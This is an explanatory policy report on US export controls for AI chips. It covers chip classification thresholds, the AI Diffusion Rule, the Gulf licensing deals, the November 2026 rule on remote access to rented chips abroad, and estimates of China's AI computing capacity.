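US jurisdiction over a chip does not by itself mean that an export needs a licence. The chip also has to be on the control list, where AI processors come under an entry called 3A090. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security divided this entry into two categories, using total processing performance (TPP) and a second measure, performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip in square millimetres

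Density matters because a buyer could otherwise get around a TPP limit by using many small, efficient chips, each of them below the threshold.

| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

A chip that meets the conditions in any row is in that row's category, with some exceptions for chips not designed or marketed for data centres. If a chip meets the conditions for both categories, the higher one, 3A090.a, applies.

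Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 and an area of 814 square millimetres:

15,800 ÷ 814 ≈ 19.4

It is in the higher category on either measure. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, is the same size but has a TPP of only about 2,370, giving it a density of about 2.9. It falls just short of every row in the table. The US government later required a licence to sell it to China anyway, so a chip below the thresholds can still be controlled.

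### From classification to licence

A supplier sending H100s from Taiwan to a data centre in Abu Dhabi has to check the destination, the nationality of the company receiving the chips and how that company will use them. Any of these can trigger a licence requirement. For instance, sales to a Chinese-owned buyer require a licence in every country.

Until July 2026, Nvidia servers needed a US export licence simply because they were going to the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The UAE was in Country Group D:4, a list based on concerns about missile technology, not AI. BIS had used this existing list, along with groups D:1 and D:5, to choose where AI chips needed a licence.

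The Commerce Department consults the Defense, State and Energy departments on licence applications. Any of them can object, so an application can take months even when the official policy favours approval. A supplier who knowingly ships without a required licence risks up to 20 years in prison. This strongly deters Nvidia and its large distributors, but is less of a deterrent to a small trading company that can close and reopen under another name.

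### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion Rule. It remains the most complete plan any government has published for controlling AI chips worldwide. The rule required a licence for advanced chips going to any country, but eased that requirement depending on the country and company involved.

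| Tier | Countries | Terms for advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | No cap; companies based there could generally import under an exception |
| Middle | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland and the UAE | Licence required; national cap of 790 million TPP through 2027 |
| Bottom | Arms-embargoed countries and Macau | Presumption of denial |

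At 15,800 TPP for each H100, the cap for a middle-tier country was

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

BIS would generally approve licences until a country reached its cap, then refuse them. A company could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, and these imports did not count towards the cap.

Vetted operators could build much more. A company based in the United States or another top-tier country could apply to become a "universal" validated end user and then build data centres in any top-tier or middle-tier country without separate licences. It had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in the top tier and could put no more than 7% in any single middle-tier country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. A cloud company with a million H100s could therefore have placed 70,000 in India,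 more than the national cap. Companies based in the middle tier could apply for "national" status, with a limit that rose to about 320,000 H100s per company in each country by the end of 2027. Both kinds of operator had to meet security standards and report to BIS.

Besides limiting quantities, the rule encouraged middle-tier countries to let vetted American companies build their large data centres, because the national caps were small and the limits for those companies were generous. The US government would then have had authority over the operator as well as the supply of chips.

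The fixed cap of 50,000 H100s would soon have become very tight. It equals about 0.1% of a world total of 40 million H100-equivalents, and Amazon's New Carlisle campus has more than 13 times the cap. BIS would have had to keep raising the cap or accept that only vetted operators could build large facilities in most countries.

### Why the rule never took effect in practice

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to repeal it. The department called the policies behind the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive", according to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by GAO, Congress's auditing agency. The department said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving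 them second-tier status.

The diplomatic complaint was well founded. The rule put 17 of the EU's 27 members in the middle tier, although goods move freely between them and the other ten. It capped Poland but not Germany, though both are NATO allies. Nvidia argued that the limits would drive foreign buyers to Chinese competitors. This was less convincing in the short run, since Huawei made few of the world's AI chips and China wanted most of those. The concern was more serious in the long run, because a country that expects American limits has a reason to fund alternatives.

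The announcement did not repeal the rule. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the department should have submitted the non-enforcement policy to Congress. GAO concluded in May 2026 that it should have, because the policy was itself a rule, and that the AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect. For eighteen months, until the November 2026 rule repealed the worldwide licence requirement, exporters had to rely on BIS's promise not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.

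### The 2026 draft for worldwide licensing

The Trump administration came close to reviving worldwide licensing in a different form. *US Commerce Department Withdraws Planned Rule on AI Chip Exports* (Republic World, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department sent other agencies a draft replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule in late February 2026. *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that companies would have needed US permission for nearly all exports of AI accelerators.

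The draft based its requirements on the size of the purchase instead of placing every country in a tier. Capacity's *Washington* (2026) describes a relatively simple review for up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, each with somewhat more computing power than two H100s. A company planning a larger cluster would have needed clearance before applying for a licence. It might also have had to disclose its business model or let US officials visit the site. American cloud companies would have needed licences for their foreign data centres too.

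Reuters' *US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips* (2026) says the draft would also have required even close allies to invest more in US data centres in order to buy large quantities of chips. The Gulf states had already accepted similar terms, but the draft would have imposed them on countries that could previously buy chips freely.

The department withdrew the draft on 13 March, about a week after the first press reports. The government website listed no reason, and an official told Bloomberg Government that discussions had been preliminary. By August officials were preparing a narrower rule on Chinese companies' access to remote servers. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* called it a "cut-down AI diffusion rule". That effort led to the November rule, which requires licences for five more countries instead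 of the whole world.

Neither administration has put a worldwide licence requirement into practice. The obstacle was probably more political than legal, since US jurisdiction over the chips already covers every destination. A worldwide requirement gives many governments a reason to object, while requirements for a few countries provoke less resistance.

### The Gulf agreements

The Gulf has become the main test of what the US government can obtain in return for chips. Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia have money, land and cheap energy, but they depend on foreign chips. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) describes their plans as a huge bet on Nvidia.

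When President Trump visited the UAE in May 2025, the two countries announced a framework for cooperation on AI and plans for a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported at the time, citing unnamed sources, that a preliminary agreement would allow the UAE to import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. About a fifth would go to G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, and the rest to American companies building data centres there.

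If those 500,000 chips were Blackwells, they would equal roughly 1.2 million H100s, about 24 times the three-year national cap set by the AI Diffusion Rule. In less than six months, the US went from limiting the UAE to a small stock of chips to offering it one of the largest concentrations in the world.

In return, the UAE promised to invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those at home. The division of the chips also gave Washington authority over most of the capacity through American operators. Two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, are likewise to operate the first part of the campus, a one-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE that G42 is building.

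#### Permission came in smaller amounts

The 500,000 figure was an upper limit in a reported agreement, which did not itself license any exports. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. Each allocation amounted to about 80,000 to 90,000 H100-equivalents, or about 0.2% of current world capacity. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements.

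Microsoft received separate licences. That month, it said it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, in the UAE and had permission to ship the equivalent of another 60,400. An A100 performs about a third as many 8-bit operations as an H100, so the total is about 26,000 H100-equivalents.

There is no good public count of deliveries since then. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reported in October 2026 that the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE were still due to start operating by the end of the year. Based on Epoch AI's January figures of 15 million H100-equivalents using 10 gigawatts, 200 megawatts could support up to about 300,000 H100-equivalents, which would be less than 1% of world capacity. The full five gigawatts could support about 7.5 million, nearly a fifth of today's total, but the world will have far more chips by the time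 the campus is complete.

#### The July 2026 exemption

On 10 July 2026 the US government changed its approach to the UAE again. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out a rule that moved the country out of Group D:4 and into A:5, a group made up mainly of close US allies. Advanced AI chips still need a licence there, but the rule exempts these recipients:

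- UAE government agencies, though not state-owned companies or government contractors
- G42 and its cloud company Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries

Other companies can ask to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. BIS also intends to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company.

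The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS extends it. If they have not become "U.S. companies" by then, they will have to apply again to keep it. The rule does not specify whether this means moving their headquarters, changing their owners or setting up an American parent. An American parent with executives and property in the United States would let Washington give G42 orders about chips it already has. A Delaware holding company still controlled by the same owners in Abu Dhabi would give Washington a legal claim but little additional practical control.

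Under the exemption, G42 can now order as many chips as it likes without the conditions that a licence could impose, and BIS can no longer examine each large purchase before it happens. BIS still receives export filings, keeps an export control officer in the country and can remove a company from the list. Its separate restrictions on military and other prohibited uses also remain.

*Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) reports that critics worry G42 could rent this capacity to Chinese companies. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary inaccurate and argued that the change would strengthen AI security, according to *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026). The critics' concern was reasonable in July, because exempting G42 as a buyer did not settle who could use its chips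 remotely. The November remote-access rule has since narrowed that gap.

AI was only one reason for the exemption. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) connects it to the UAE's growing role in US strategy towards Iran and to sales for American companies. The rule's own explanation cites military cooperation and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. A country that is useful to Washington in other ways can evidently get better terms for chips, so the controls it faces may tighten or loosen for reasons unrelated to how safely it runs its data centres.

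Saudi Arabia did not receive the same exemption. It is in Group D:4, so a company such as Humain still needs a licence for each purchase. Humain's data centres therefore depend more directly on US government decisions than G42's do, at least until April.

### A close ally that needs no licence

Much of this control exists in law but is not in use, as Japan's case shows. An H100 shipped from Taiwan to Osaka falls under the foreign direct product rule and category 3A090.a, just like one shipped to Abu Dhabi, but Japan is not among the destinations that require a licence. A Japanese company can therefore buy a hundred thousand H100s without US permission, as long as it does not plan to resell them or rent out significant capacity to Chinese companies.

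The US government could end this freedom quickly. The November 2026 rule lets the Commerce Secretary extend the licence requirement to "any additional country" after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says this power is for countries with a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, and it would be hard to argue that Japan is one. But BIS could also write a new rule with a different justification, and it would not have to publish a proposal first. It could also require licences only for particular Japanese buyers by sending Nvidia an "is-informed" letter.

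Membership of a favoured country group gives a country little protection. The UAE joined Group A:5 in July, but the rule that added it kept the licence requirement for most buyers there. Singapore, a close security partner, was one of the five countries that BIS added in November.

Using this power against Japan would harm US interests, because chip factories need materials and equipment that Japanese companies make. It would also give other allies reason to fear the same treatment. Washington's power over Japanese computing capacity is best understood as an option it could use in a serious dispute, not as control over what happens in Japanese data centres today.

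### What a country loses when new chips stop

A country that loses access to new chips keeps the ones it has, and better training methods will let it train more capable models on them. But its share of world capacity shrinks as other countries add chips.

If world capacity multiplies by *g* each year, chips less than a year old make up this share of the stock, ignoring retirements:

1 − 1/*g*

Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that AI computing capacity was growing 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, about 70% of all capacity (1 − 1/3.3) is less than a year old. A country that starts the year with 3% of the world total and keeps all its chips, but receives no new ones, ends with 0.9% (3% ÷ 3.3), so its share falls by about 70%.

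The effect is weaker at the more recent rate of 2.6-fold, and it would weaken further if growth slowed, as the table shows.

| Yearly growth of world capacity | Stock under a year old | Original share left after one year | After two years | Time for the share to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | 70% | 30% | 9% | 7 months |
| 2.6-fold | 62% | 38% | 15% | 9 months |
| 1.5-fold | 33% | 67% | 44% | 21 months |
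| 1.2-fold | 17% | 83% | 69% | 46 months |

These figures assume that other buyers take the chips the country would have bought, which is likely while demand exceeds supply. They also assume that the country cannot smuggle chips or buy them from a supplier outside US control. A country that could replace half of its lost deliveries would fall behind much more slowly.

Even a delay in licensing can shrink a buyer's share of world computing capacity, because that capacity is growing so fast. About six months passed between the UAE's agreement with the United States in May 2025 and the licence for G42. If world capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, a buyer that receives nothing for six months loses 38% of its share. Officials can therefore put considerable pressure on a company by leaving its application unanswered.

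Fast growth also limits the damage from a mistaken approval. If Washington regrets a large sale and stops further deliveries, the chips already delivered lose most of their relative importance within two years. The buyer could still do harm with them in the meantime, particularly by training a dangerous model in the first few months.

If growth slows to 1.2-fold a year, a country cut off from new chips would keep more than two-thirds of its share after two years, which might be long enough to find another supplier or wait for a new US administration. Chips that Washington had already approved would also matter for much longer, so the Gulf states would have good reason to buy as many as possible while permission lasted.

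The power to refuse chips would still be useful if growth were slow, because old chips eventually fail or become too expensive to run. If chips last five years and a country has bought them at a steady rate, it needs to replace a fifth of them each year to maintain its capacity. A refusal would then reduce the number of chips the country has running as well as its share of the world's chips, but the full effect would take five years.

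## Renting chips across borders

A Chinese company that cannot import Nvidia's newest chips can still use them by renting capacity in a data centre in another country, such as Malaysia or Japan. The chips stay there, and the company sends its data over the internet and gets a trained model back. Until November 2026, US export law generally did not require permission for this.

### Why renting was not an export

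In 2008 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received a letter asking whether the export rules covered cloud computing. BIS (2009) replied that selling computing power falls outside the rules because the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". Providers therefore did not have to ask about their customers' nationality.

Under the opinion, sending controlled software or unpublished technical instructions to a customer still counted as an export. Americans also still could not knowingly provide a service that directly helped with chemical or biological weapons, or with missiles in certain countries. Five years later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to software that customers use on a provider's server without downloading it.

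Both opinions predate large AI models, but they became much more important in October 2022, when the United States began restricting AI chip sales to China. A Chinese company needed a licence to buy an H100 but could legally rent ten thousand of them.

The November 2026 remote-access rule narrows this position, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Renting out computing power is still not an export in itself, but the rule requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre that will rent them to certain customers. BIS had already accepted a similar restriction in its 2009 opinion. If a computer was exported on condition that certain nationals could not use it, the condition still applied when the owner used the machine to sell a service. However, BIS thought such conditions made no sense in a cloud where nobody could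 tell which machine a customer was using.

### How much Chinese companies rent, and where

Nobody publishes a count of the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so we can only estimate lower and upper bounds. Deals that journalists have uncovered give a lower bound. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes two. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, has used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000. *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) relays a Financial Times report about Nscale, a British cloud company whose Chinese customers include ByteDance and Tencent. Tencent is to get 6,000 GB300 chips in Indonesia.

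The three deals with known chip counts total 23,300 chips, or about 55,000 H100-equivalents, barely 0.1% of world capacity. The rest of Nscale's $3 billion would raise that total. Tencent's Japanese deal works out at $80,000 a chip, and at that price $3 billion would pay for about 37,500 chips. The minimum total would then be about 125,000 H100-equivalents, though the contracts may differ in length.

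*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are commercially available to rent. Chinese companies cannot be renting more than that, and they are certainly renting far less, because the 9 million includes capacity in the United States and serves customers worldwide. The upper limit for renting outside the United States and China is lower, at about 7 million, since only 18% of the world's capacity is there.

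A reasonable guess is 400,000 to 800,000 H100-equivalents, or 1% to 2% of world capacity. This assumes that journalists have found only a minority of the deals. Renting on this scale would add 10% to 20% to the roughly 4 million H100-equivalents located in China. It would also give Chinese companies access to some of Nvidia's newest chips, which few of them can obtain at home.

In principle, one could check the guess by subtracting the capacity Chinese companies have at home from the capacity they need. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates from demand that China uses about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, nearly the same as a separate estimate based on supply. The author admits that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. A 10% error in either would be about 280,000 H100-equivalents, so the comparison is too imprecise to show how much capacity is rented. The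 companion article on supply argues that the US government will not know this figure either unless cloud providers have to identify their customers.

Most of the known renting takes place in Southeast Asia. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest large language models in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia, and TechSpot reports a steady shift offshore after Washington tightened chip controls in April 2025. *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times analysis of 85 large data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. Companies with Chinese customers or part-Chinese ownership built at least 29 of them. American banks, hedge funds and state pension administrators had invested nearly $7.5 billion in such companies by the end of September.

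Chinese cloud companies and data-centre operators are also expanding in the region, according to Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026). Because their headquarters are in China, they need a licence for advanced chips wherever they operate. But a Chinese company can own a data-centre building while a company from another country owns the servers inside it. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese developers have also been negotiating to rent Nvidia's Rubin chips in Southeast Asia and elsewhere outside China.

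### What the November rule controls

The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the remote-access rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The rule runs to 132 pages and took effect without a prior comment period (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS may then revise the rule.

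The main control applies worldwide. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give "significant" computing power to a company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. BIS decides licence applications case by case, so the rule does not ban these rentals outright.

#### Knowledge

"Knowledge" is broader in export law than in ordinary speech and includes "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. A server maker that sells 10,000 chips to a small Malaysian company whose one large customer is a Chinese AI developer cannot escape the rule by never asking who that customer is. Under the rule, data centres and chip exporters are also expected to investigate who owns their customers. A supplier that makes proper enquiries and finds nothing suspicious does not need a licence under this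 control, even if the buyer has lied.

#### The threshold

Computing power counts as significant above a total TPP of 12 million. At about 15,800 for each H100, that is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

Blackwell chips score at least twice as high, so 380 of them, or slightly more than five full racks, would be enough to reach the threshold. INF Tech's 2,300 chips amount to at least six times the threshold, and Tencent's 15,000 to nearly 40 times.

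This is a low threshold for a rule meant to control the training of advanced models. Even at their theoretical peak, 760 H100s would take more than four years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Tan suggested that BIS could examine only clusters large enough to train frontier models, which would have exempted most smaller customers. But a low threshold makes it harder to assemble a large cluster from small pieces, and several hundred chips are enough to adapt an existing model or run it for many users.

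#### Linked data centres

The rule adds up capacity across "linked data centers", so operators cannot avoid the threshold simply by spreading a customer over several buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Most large clouds connect their sites in a similar way. The firm suggests that operators consider separating the capacity that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

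The rule is less clear about how to count several customers at one site. Its introduction refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and elsewhere to "companies". If two unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 400 H100s from the same data centre, neither reaches the threshold alone, but together they exceed it.

#### Later changes of use

The control still applies after the chips are delivered. If a Malaysian data centre buys chips to serve local banks and later wants to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, the owner or operator must first get a licence. BIS bases this requirement on its power over transfers to a new use within a foreign country, even though no hardware moves.

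A foreign company also cannot avoid US law by arguing that its servers contain too few American parts. Export rules often exempt foreign-made goods with less than a certain share of American content, but the November rule has no such exemption for these chips.

#### Recommender systems

Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for social media users or products for online shoppers, are exempt. The exemption could matter a great deal to ByteDance, since TikTok depends on such a system. But the same chips can also train a language model. Cloud providers generally say they do not monitor what customers run, according to Tan, though they have the technical means. An operator that relies on the exemption will probably need to monitor what its customer runs, or at least obtain convincing evidence of it.

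#### The five countries

The separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies regardless of who the final customers are. According to Stan, the exporter must file monthly reports to use the exemption for companies with a US headquarters or parent.

The exemption covers only this country-based requirement. If an American cloud company in Malaysia planned to rent 5,000 H100s to ByteDance, the supplier would still need a licence because of the Chinese customer. Nscale is British, so new chips for its Indonesian site need a licence whether or not Tencent uses them.

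### Three customers

These three invented customers show how the main control works. None of them uses the chips for a recommender system.

| Customer | Capacity rented | Total TPP | Licence needed for this customer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen company | 5,000 H100s at one site in Malaysia | 79 million | Yes |
| Singaporean company in which a Chinese investor owns 20% | 5,000 H100s at one site in Malaysia | 79 million | Probably not |
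| Shenzhen company | 300 H100s at each of four sites | 4.7 million a site, 19 million altogether | Only if the sites are linked |

The subsidiary is the easy case because its ultimate parent is in Shenzhen, even if it has its own directors, staff and bank account in Singapore.

The Singaporean company has its headquarters outside the embargoed countries, and a 20% stake would not normally make the investor its parent. The data centre still has to investigate the stake, because the rule's due diligence covers "any direct or indirect ownership or control". It might find that the investor appoints most of the directors or plans to use the chips itself. The rule covers indirect access, so a licence would be needed if the Singaporean company gave its investor more than 760 H100s' worth of capacity. Otherwise, the only remaining requirement is the one for Malaysia, which applies unless an American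 company owns the data centre.

The rule is weakest in the third customer's case. If one operator runs all four sites as a single cloud, the sites are linked and their combined 19 million TPP is over the threshold. But the Shenzhen company could rent from four unrelated providers and connect the sites with its own software. Each provider would see a customer well below the threshold and might have no reason to suspect that it was also renting elsewhere. Splitting the work makes it harder to train a single model, because the chips need fast connections to each other, but it is a much smaller obstacle to running finished models or doing many separate experiments.

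Tan points out that customers can also use shell companies to hide who owns them and virtual private networks to hide where their users are. Congress's auditors have found BIS already stretched by enforcing the hardware controls, so data centres will have to do most of the checking, and they lose money whenever they turn a customer away.

### Rentals that began before the rule

Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". This penalty is unusual because breaking an export rule normally leads to fines or prosecution. BIS may have doubted that it could punish a company for continuing a service that involved no new delivery.

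The rule also addresses whether earlier deployments were lawful. The Bureau of Industry and Security calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", which already require a licence to supply advanced chips "for" companies with Chinese headquarters. On a broad reading of "for", a Malaysian company that bought a cluster solely to serve ByteDance needed a licence from the start. The company and its suppliers would then risk penalties, and US law restricts the sale and servicing of unlawfully exported chips.

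Morrison Foerster says the assertions about earlier deployments can be challenged, and the 2009 and 2014 opinions are an obvious basis for doing so. Wiley concludes that before November, export controls did not bar data centres from giving customers remote access to chips, even in places where shipping those chips would have required a licence. Morrison Foerster adds that the status of some older guidance had been unclear since May 2025, when BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which had partly codified that guidance.

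The operators seem to have the better argument about ordinary cloud services with many customers. Their argument is weaker when a company bought a cluster for one Chinese customer and had little other business, because the arrangement looks more like buying chips on that customer's behalf.

### The Megaspeed inquiry

US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, of passing on Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China. The accusations remain unproven. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, which Alice Huang, then a Megaspeed executive, reportedly helped broker. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after disclosures about a relationship with Alice Huang, a week before the Commerce Department's remote access rule came out. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that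 the rule could help the department answer its critics.

The legal outcome depends on what Megaspeed did with the chips and who controls the company. If it kept them in Southeast Asia and rented them to Chinese customers, it can rely on the 2009 opinion for the period before November. If it sent them to China, it needed a licence under rules that have existed for years. Stan describes Megaspeed as a Singapore company, while Johnson describes it as Chinese. If its ultimate parent is in China, its suppliers needed a licence to sell it advanced chips, even for a data centre with no Chinese customers.

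### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been considering a more direct solution, the Remote Access Security Act, which would redefine exports to include remote access so that BIS could require a licence for the rental itself. The House passed a first version in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed a revised version in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The Senate has not passed it, and if this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 without a vote, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill.

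The Act would add most to US control over data centres in the United States. Export controls do not cover domestic sales, so the November rule does not stop a Chinese company from renting a server in Texas. Tan thinks such renting probably happens, but that Chinese companies prefer other countries because Washington can collect intelligence more easily on US soil. Restricting only foreign data centres gives them a reason to rent in the United States instead. The Act would also give BIS a firmer legal basis for controlling foreign rentals, because it would no longer have to find a delivery or transfer of chips to regulate.

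It would not restrict anything until BIS wrote rules under it and decided which customers and chips those rules covered.

### Whether to cut off rented access

Supporters of the controls consider it inconsistent to ban selling a chip to a company while letting that company use the same chip over a network. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, says in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that China had exploited such loopholes for years. Controls on renting also make permission to buy chips more valuable, since a company with no other source has more reason to accept the US government's conditions. The government could then ask for more in return.

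The main argument for letting Chinese companies rent chips is that an operator can close a rented account within minutes, whereas Washington cannot control chips that have already been sold to them. Renting can also reveal what Chinese developers are doing, because US intelligence agencies can legally obtain information about foreigners from American cloud providers. Tan adds that a ban would push Chinese companies to other suppliers, so the threat of a cut-off would have little value in a later crisis.

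The US government has much more control over rented chips when the operator is American. It can order Microsoft to close an account, but it can only threaten to cut off a Malaysian company's future supply of chips. Closing an account also doesn't recover models the customer has already trained. A developer that spends six months training a model on rented chips can download the weights and run them in China after the lease ends.

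Opponents of a ban also expect it to help Chinese chipmakers. Data centres in Southeast Asia might buy Huawei's chips to avoid the cost of checking customers, and host countries might then adopt Chinese technical standards. Tan acknowledges that Chinese suppliers now have very few AI chips to spare for export. Beijing already presses its technology companies to use domestic chips, so a ban would strengthen an existing incentive. Many leases signed today run for five to seven years, and the risk will grow if Huawei can supply large clusters abroad before they end.

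China could also retaliate. When the United States extended its export controls to subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies in 2025, China limited exports of rare earths, and both sides later suspended their measures for a year. China makes 93% of the world's magnets, which the American defence industry needs. Southeast Asian governments complain instead that Washington is regulating whom businesses on their soil may serve.

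The November rule allows a compromise because BIS reviews each application individually. It could approve leases from American operators that keep records and can close accounts quickly, and refuse leases from companies it has little authority over. Washington would then keep most of the advantages of renting, and Chinese customers would have less reason to switch to Huawei. But those customers might not agree to rent from American operators, since many chose Southeast Asian providers partly to avoid American scrutiny.

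## China's capacity and what remains within US reach

About 10% of the world's AI computing capacity, or roughly 4 million H100-equivalents, is in China. This capacity consists of American chips that Chinese companies bought legally, American chips that reached China in breach of export controls, and Chinese-designed chips. The US government cannot stop anyone in China from using these chips, but it still has some influence over how many more China gets.

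### Three sources of chips

ChinaTalk estimated how much capacity China had from each source around the end of 2025. The table uses those estimates for legal purchases and Chinese designs, and Epoch AI's slightly later estimate for smuggled chips.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| American chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 23% |
| American chips smuggled in | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | 33% |
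| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 45% |

These add up to about 2 million H100-equivalents, a tenth of the 20 million that the world's leading chip designers had sold. The total excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. A reader of the ChinaTalk article pointed to a Chinese government speech that gives a similar total, 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. That would equal about 1.6 million H100s if it refers to ordinary 16-bit operations, which is unclear from the quoted figure.

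Huawei alone should produce about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, which would bring China's total to 2.9 million. The rest of the 4 million would have to come from other Chinese designers, weaker American chips and chips smuggled in this year, and nobody has published a good count of these. If these sources add little, China's share of world capacity is closer to 7% or 8% than to 10%.

### Chips bought legally

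Most of the chips that China bought legally after 2022 were models that Nvidia had weakened to fit US limits.

| Period of sale | Main Nvidia chips | Number | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to October 2022 | A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | A800 and H800 | 237,000 | 155,000 |
| After October 2023, to April 2025 | H20 | 1.5 million | 224,000 |

The October 2022 controls covered chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips. Nvidia slowed the links and sold the modified chips as the A800 and H800. The H800 could do as much arithmetic as an H100, and Chinese companies bought about 116,000 of them before BIS restricted both models a year later. Those H800s still make up a quarter of the legally bought capacity.

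The H20 has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed, but it reads its memory very quickly, which matters a lot for running a trained model. ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 for that purpose. Counting China's H20s in H100-equivalents therefore understates how useful they are for serving customers.

In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which effectively banned those sales. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* notes that Nvidia sold none there in its next full quarter. Washington lifted the restriction in July, but Beijing then restricted imports and sales did not resume.

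#### The January 2026 rule on H200s

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's arithmetic speed. In January 2026 BIS issued a rule allowing case-by-case licences for chips up to the level of the H200 and AMD's MI325X. According to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), by the Washington think tank IFP, exports to China may not exceed half the volume shipped to customers for use in the United States. IFP estimates that this limit would allow between 787,000 and one million H200s. Applicants must also certify that a sale will not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve American customers.

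IFP argues that newly made H200s would almost certainly take up such capacity. They use the same memory stacks as Nvidia's newer B200, and the memory makers had sold out their 2026 production. Making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 B200s, so the United States would lose 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained. This calculation assumes that the memory makers cannot increase output, and it does not apply to the 700,000 H200s that Nvidia reportedly had in stock in late 2025.

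#### Beijing's limits on imports

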